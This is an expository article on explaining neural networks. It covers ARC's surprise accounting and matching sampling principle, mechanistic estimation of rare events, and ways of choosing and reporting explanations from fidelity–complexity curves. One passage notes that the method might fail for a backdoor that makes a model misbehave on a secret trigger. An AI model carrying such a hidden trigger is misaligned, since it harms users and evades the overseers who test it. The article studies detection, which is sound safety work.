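Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed the size of the weights. ARC next studied a network that reads three numbers and has 32 parameters. The researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid repeating similar checks. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which is 98.5%, and these were roughly as efficient as testing it on random inputs. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, but are less sure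 than with the ten-parameter one. They also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands five of its 16 hidden neurons fairly well. One approximately records the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. The other three each compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of those maximums leave out one earlier number. Such a "leave-one-out" maximum is useful because it differs from the overall maximum only when the omitted number is the largest, and then it equals the second-largest.

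Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy and doesn't claim to understand it fully.

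ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this accuracy from the weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Testing the network on 1,000 random lists takes about three million multiplications and typically gives an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

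Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet, though readers have described parts of the network. One fitted a simple formula to four of the neurons, and it accounted for about 99% of the variation in their activations. Another described how the hidden state moves in a spiral as more numbers arrive. But neither reported an estimate that matches random testing. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still called this target surprisingly difficult to reach for such small models, and ARC's list of posts includes no announcement of a solution.

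### Objections and replies

Several readers of the 2024 proposal questioned how it counts bits. One asked why noticing the final OR gate counts as only one bit of surprise. Hilton replied that this follows from a "somewhat arbitrary" decision to consider only AND and OR gates, each equally likely. If nine gates in ten were normally ORs, noticing an OR would be 0.15 bits of surprise and noticing an AND would be 3.3. ARC calls the assumed population of circuits a reference class. Hilton acknowledged that the arbitrary choice of class is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise, and that the core of the problem is unresolved.

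The same reader pointed out that an explanation also has to specify which gate it describes, which takes about 3.9 bits with 15 gates. Hilton's reply didn't address this point. Including these bits would raise the total for the final OR gate from 107.25 to about 111.2, but it would not affect the 23-bit explanation, which covers all the gates in a fixed order. The addition could matter much more in a large network, where an explanation might pick out a few of many millions of parts.

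Someone else asked how the proposal differs from minimum description length (MDL), which also adds the bits needed to state an account to the bits needed to specify what it leaves out. Hilton answered that MDL is used to choose a model for a dataset. Here the dataset would be the 256 inputs, all labelled TRUE, and the best model would be a circuit that outputs TRUE whatever its inputs. That circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the original circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting is used to evaluate explanations of why the original circuit's parts produce this result.

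This distinguishes surprise accounting from MDL applied to a model's outputs, as in the rule lists for the bank's network. The difference is smaller for methods that describe a network's own parameters, because those methods also have to account for how the network works.

The circuit has only 256 inputs, so we can check every one to confirm that it always outputs TRUE. But a safety researcher usually wants to know whether a model will ever do something dangerous, and can't test every input. Hilton suggested starting with a claim that sampling can support, such as "the model does this less than once in a million times", then finding the best explanation of that claim and using it to calculate how rare the behaviour really is. For the circuit, the best explanation of "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs" is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that the output is TRUE on the other 1% as well.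 This method works only if the best explanation of the common cases also covers the rare ones. It might fail for a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a secret trigger.

For real networks, it isn't clear how to measure the surprise of an explanation. It could be the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, the information the explanation adds about the network's activations, or the computation needed to use it. The first two agree in the Boolean circuit, but nobody has shown that they agree in general.

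### Squared error against computation

ARC now relies more on a simpler measure, the squared error of a mechanistic estimate for a given amount of computation. A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from a model's structure instead of inferred from sampled outputs. This measure again gives a curve of accuracy against computation, and the curve to beat is that of random sampling. ARC says the measure is easier to work with than surprise accounting and more relevant to its main application, estimating the probability of rare events.

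ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing the structure of a rare event helps in estimating its probability. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the disaster requires these three independent failures can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that knowledge, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single disaster.

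The two measures agree for the ten-parameter network, where a handful of operations estimated the accuracy to within one part in 13,000 and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. They can also disagree. Wu's estimate for the largest-number network is fast and accurate but probably has too much total surprise. ARC generally considers it easier to match sampling than to achieve full understanding.

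Neither measure requires the explanation to be readable. It can be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow, provided a program can use it. A user who wants an explanation they can read therefore needs a separate measure of complexity.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. If N random runs of a network are averaged, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. In its first form, the matching sampling principle says that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the network's parameters, that allows a mechanistic method to satisfy two conditions for every N:

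time ≤ constant × time for N runs

squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

The reasoning behind the principle is that a large gap between a simple estimate and the truth must have a cause. Suppose a simple estimate is that a circuit with 100 true–false inputs outputs TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Two parts of the circuit might be correlated because they share inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or it might be that only ten of the inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to list those ten inputs, because the method can check the 1,024 cases itself.

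This first form has a loophole. An explanation could state the network's average output and the method could repeat it, which would give a perfect estimate without explaining anything.

ARC's fix is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. The method receives a random context and has to estimate the average output over all values of x. Its squared error, averaged over the contexts, must be no higher than sampling's. If the context has 20 bits, there are about a million averages to estimate. A short explanation of a small network can't list them all, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them. The fix requires many different contexts, because if there were only a few, a list of answers would still be short enough.

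The principle also gives no method for finding the explanation. A second version, "train and explain", requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes at most about as long as the training itself. ARC says this could double the cost of training, which it considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a method starts with a simple argument that a network's average output is 0, then tests 100 of about a million possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate about 0.0001, because it would revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs. ARC accepts this counterintuitive result because it thinks that if the output really is always 1, there is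 a short explanation of why, and the method should use that instead.

The best evidence for the principle so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs, plain networks in which each layer feeds into the next. Its method describes the activations at each layer by their averages and correlations, plus higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates how each layer changes these statistics to estimate the network's average output, without running any inputs through the network.

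For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, while that many samples would usually not include such an event.

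The researchers proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the method eventually beats sampling as the layers get wider and the required error gets smaller. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. Very deep networks remain an open problem. ARC has since launched a public contest for better estimates of random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In *predicting a network without running*, one entrant, jamesrahenry, reports that carefully designed sampling was still the best approach in the first phase.

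A trained network is harder because training can create relationships that the method assumes are absent. When the researchers used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, it worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method's accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights.

### Structure as compression

To handle trained networks, ARC needs a general way to write down their structure. The current best guess is a form of compression based on sophistication, according to one ARC researcher's personal view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

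Kolmogorov complexity counts both structure and noise. A million fair coin flips have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, although "a million random flips" describes everything important about them. Sophistication counts only the structure. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the object, where the set is small enough that picking the object out of it takes only random-looking bits.

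Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Recording a million flips takes about 469,000 bits. But a very short program can specify the set of all sequences with 90% heads, and the rest is noise, so the sophistication is tiny. A trained network could have much higher sophistication, because training gives its weights many specific relationships.

This resembles surprise accounting, since the program describes the structure and the remaining bits describe what it leaves unexplained. It could also make the choice of reference class less arbitrary, because the set serves as the class and is selected by compression rather than by the analyst. However, program length still depends on the programming language.

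A network that looks very unusual among random networks may be typical of some other set. ARC hopes that an explanation can specify that set, so that a method designed for typical networks might work on it too.

Sophistication is impossible to compute in general, so ARC would have to limit how long the programs may run. The overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program could reproduce the network from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers, but running it would mean repeating the whole training process. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

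A network's finished weights may also hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from its outputs. If weights could hide structure in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training.

This part of the work is at an early stage. The overview says that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a major warning sign.

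## Choosing one explanation from the curve and reporting it

A curve usually contains several explanations that no other explanation dominates, so someone who needs only one still has to choose. In *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond (2025) reviews the usual ways of choosing a formula from such a curve and finds that they have no rigorous justification, yet "may radically alter the outcome of the regression".

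### Four rules, four answers

Suppose an analyst fits six rule lists to another bank's network. Two of the selection rules below use the last three columns of the table, and the highest value in each of those columns is in bold.

| Rules | Disagreement (%) | PySR's score | Depth of bend, linear size axis | Depth of bend, logarithmic size axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | **0.255** | 0.22 | 0.05 |
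| 4 | 22 | 0.171 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.132 | **0.52** | 0.15 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.49 | **0.17** |
| 32 | 4 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |

Four common rules give four different lists:

- A size budget of five rules gives the list with 4.
- A fidelity threshold of 5% disagreement gives the list with 16.
- The bend in the curve, on ordinary axes, is at the list with 8.
- The largest fidelity gain per unit of complexity, as PySR scores it, belongs to the list with 2.

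A size budget assumes that the reader has a firm limit, like the loan officer with the five-rule form, and that complexity below that limit adds no burden. A budget is riskier for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse but Wrong* found that setting the wrong L0 makes them mix features.

To set a fidelity threshold, the analyst must know how much error is acceptable. Gao and colleagues used one to compare circuit sizes across models. Small differences near the threshold can change which explanation is chosen. Lowering the limit from 5% to 4.9% doubles the list from 16 rules to 32. If the 16-rule list's true disagreement is exactly 5%, its measured disagreement on a fresh sample of 1,000 applications would exceed the 5% limit nearly half the time.

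PySR, the formula-search program, scores each formula against the next simpler one on its curve:

score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity)

The logarithm means that cutting the error from 40% to 20% counts as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. This works well when an exact formula exists, because the loss falls sharply once the search finds it. A network's behaviour often has no such formula, and then the highest score can go to a very short explanation that is wrong 31% of the time. The score also depends on which neighbouring explanations the search found. If it had missed the 2-rule list, the 4-rule list would have had the highest score, 0.199.

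*SymTorch* (2026), which replaces parts of neural networks with formulas, and *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of colliding atomic nuclei, both describe PySR as choosing the formula with the highest score. But according to PySR's *API Reference*, the program by default first drops every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then chooses the one with the highest score among the rest. In the example, only the lists with 16 and 32 rules remain after the first step, so the default picks the list with 16 rules, while the highest score alone would pick the one with 2.

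This default also depends on how the analyst defines the loss. If the 5 and the 4 were root-mean-square errors, squaring them would raise their ratio from 1.25 to 1.56, and the default would switch to 32 rules. Squaring would also double every score, but the order of the scores would stay the same.

Choosing the shortest total message avoids having to set a separate exchange rate between size and error. Desmond prefers this method for formulas and regards PySR's score as an improvised substitute. The result still depends on the code and the number of applications. With the earlier code of 30 bits per rule, this method selects 16 rules for 1,000 applications and 32 for 100,000.

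### Why the bend moves

People often look for the "knee" or "elbow" of a curve, where the gains in fidelity start to level off. One way to locate it is to rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the ends of the curve, and take the point furthest below the line. The table gives each point's vertical distance below that line.

The deepest point is the list with 8 rules on a linear size axis and the list with 16 on a logarithmic axis, although the lists and their errors are the same. The step from 16 to 32 rules takes up more than half the width of the linear axis but only a fifth of the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic axis shrinks the flat end of the curve and moves the bend towards it.

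The position of the bend also depends on the range of lists plotted. If the analyst adds a list with 64 rules and 3% disagreement, the bend on the linear axis moves from 8 rules to 16, even though nobody would choose the new list. Measuring the bend by the angle between neighbouring segments instead of by depth also gives 16, even on the original axes and range.

Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, report that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted. They add that many methods return a point somewhere in the middle of the curve even when the trade-off there is not especially sharp.

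Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, found the same problem in clustering, where analysts use an elbow to choose the number of groups. The plots looked much alike for data with three clear groups and for data with none. On data with 25 groups, eight automatic elbow detectors gave answers from 3 to 38. Schubert wants researchers to abandon the method. A bend in the fidelity–simplicity curve may still be a reasonable place to start looking for an explanation, but it is weak grounds for a final choice.

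*Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman-α Forest Emulator* (Behmer, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines the knee differently, as the simplest valid formula whose loss is within 10% of the lowest. This is a fidelity threshold measured from the best available fit, and in the rule-list example it selects the list with 32 rules. For eight of the emulator's 11 parameters, this knee differed from PySR's default choice, but in a separate test both choices led to the same conclusions about whether each formula's slope matched the emulator's.

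### Comparing whole curves

Comparing two methods means comparing their curves. If one curve is at least as good at every size and better at some, that method is better, but often the curves cross. Suppose method X produces a 2-rule list with 20% disagreement and a 6-rule list with 15%, while method Y produces an 8-rule list with 10% and a 16-rule list with 4%. X is better for anyone who can read at most seven rules, and Y is better for everyone else.

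Researchers often reduce each curve to one number, such as its average fidelity over a range of sizes. The range determines how much small explanations count, as it did in the circuit benchmark. Another common number is the hypervolume, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. With two axes, the hypervolume is an area.

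If the reference point is 20 rules and 40% disagreement, X's area is

(6 − 2) × (40 − 20) + (20 − 6) × (40 − 15) = 430

and Y's is 384, so X wins. If the reference point is 40 rules and 40% disagreement, X's area is 930 and Y's is 1,104, so Y wins. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, give a similar example of a reversal.

According to *R2 v2* (2024), a distant reference point gives more weight to the ends of the curve, while a close one excludes points beyond it. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common convention of placing the reference point past the worst values on the combined frontier by a tenth of the range on each axis. Here that puts it at 17.4 rules and 21.6% disagreement, and Y wins by 117 to 82. The convention makes results easier to reproduce, but it isn't based on what a reader of rule lists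 needs.

*R2 v2* also credits hypervolume with never ranking a curve above one that is better throughout. But those curves can be ranked without a number, and when curves cross, the hypervolume ranking can depend entirely on the reference point.

Li and Yao's own measure, dominance move, needs no reference point. It is the shortest total distance that one method's points would have to move to match or beat all of the other method's points. Y's points would have to move by 6 rules and X's by 11 percentage points. Preferring Y on this basis assumes that 11 percentage points are worth more than 6 rules, so the comparison still depends on an exchange rate between the two.

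When two curves cross, it is usually best to report where they cross and which method is better on each side. Someone who needs an explanation and doesn't care which method produced it can merge the two sets of points and remove the dominated ones. In this example, all four lists would remain.

### Two studies from November 2026

*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) compares three ways to explain classifiers that can give one item several labels. White's method, FLEX, fits a weighted sum of features for every label at once. Of the other two, one fits a separate decision tree for each label and the other fits a separate sparse weighted sum. White plots fidelity, measured by AUC, against the number of features per label on a logarithmic axis.

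FLEX's curve rises steadily on all five datasets. The trees' curve peaks early and then falls. On a music dataset, for example, it drops from 0.858 with about three features to 0.764 with about 20. White concludes that the choice of budget matters a great deal with trees but hardly at all with FLEX.

The comparison does not support this conclusion, because White reports scoring FLEX on the data it was fitted to and the other two methods on held-out data. The fall in the trees' curve is a sign of overfitting. FLEX might also overfit, but scoring it on its fitting data would hide this. On an email dataset with 1,001 features, each label had only about 64 positive examples on average. A fair test would fit all three methods on one half of the data and score them on the other.

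The falling part of the trees' curve is also dominated, so an analyst with a budget of 20 features could keep the three-feature tree and its AUC of 0.858. The curves also cross. The methods are broadly similar with up to five features, and from about 20 features FLEX matches or leads on four of the five datasets, but only with its more favourable scoring.

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, apply a fidelity threshold to explanations in words. They use PySR to find a formula and then look for the simplest accurate description of it:

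1. One copy of a small language model describes the formula, starting with a single sentence about the overall trend.
2. A second copy reads only the description and tries to write down the formula.
3. A program compares the two formulas on 200 inputs. The description passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the data.
4. If it fails, the first copy writes a more detailed description, up to a full account of every term.

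The formula stays the same across five levels of increasing detail. Of 250 runs, 84% passed, most of them at the second level, which requires only each term and the direction of its effect.

Such a description shouldn't contain enough information to recover most formulas to within 2%, so the model probably included coefficients that the prompt didn't ask for. The levels therefore measure how much detail the prompt requested. Counting the words or bits in the description itself would measure complexity better.

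On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different fits by PySR. Mayrhuber and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model's reading of the descriptions, although each run also involved writing new ones. On two of those four datasets, all ten fits produced the same formula, so differences between fits could not have mattered there. Still, if the fidelity check is this noisy, one passing run doesn't establish the simplest adequate description, and the analyst should repeat the check several times.

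### What to report

Readers can judge a chosen explanation only if they know how the analyst drew the curve and picked the point. A report should give:

1. Both measures, including what counts as one unit of complexity and the scale and range of each axis.
2. The baseline for any normalised fidelity score, including the type of ablation, and the reference point for any hypervolume.
3. The data, including how many inputs there were, where they came from, and which ones each method used for fitting and for scoring.
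4. The number of random seeds and the spread of results. When Behmer and colleagues fitted only the emulator's values, they found a formula with accurate slopes for one parameter only at a size limit of 35 or more, and only with some seeds. A seed alone may not make a run repeatable either, since PySR also requires its deterministic setting and no parallel processing.
5. The search effort, such as the size limit, number of iterations and computing time. Desmond tested six programs on 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve. An exhaustive search found the exact formula with seven nodes, and one other program found a longer version with 11. The remaining four, including PySR, missed it, so their curves looked almost flat where a large improvement was available.
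6. The discarded points and the reasons for discarding them. Behmer and colleagues left 85 of 416 candidate formulas out of one graph, because they ignored the parameter, contained very large constants or had unusable slopes. For one parameter, this filter removed the formula with the lowest loss, 9.56, and the knee among the remaining formulas had a loss of 27.49.
7. The selection rule, its settings and any exceptions. The researchers who studied colliding nuclei chose from 25 independent runs and disclosed that in a few cases they had overridden PySR's score in favour of a more accurate formula.
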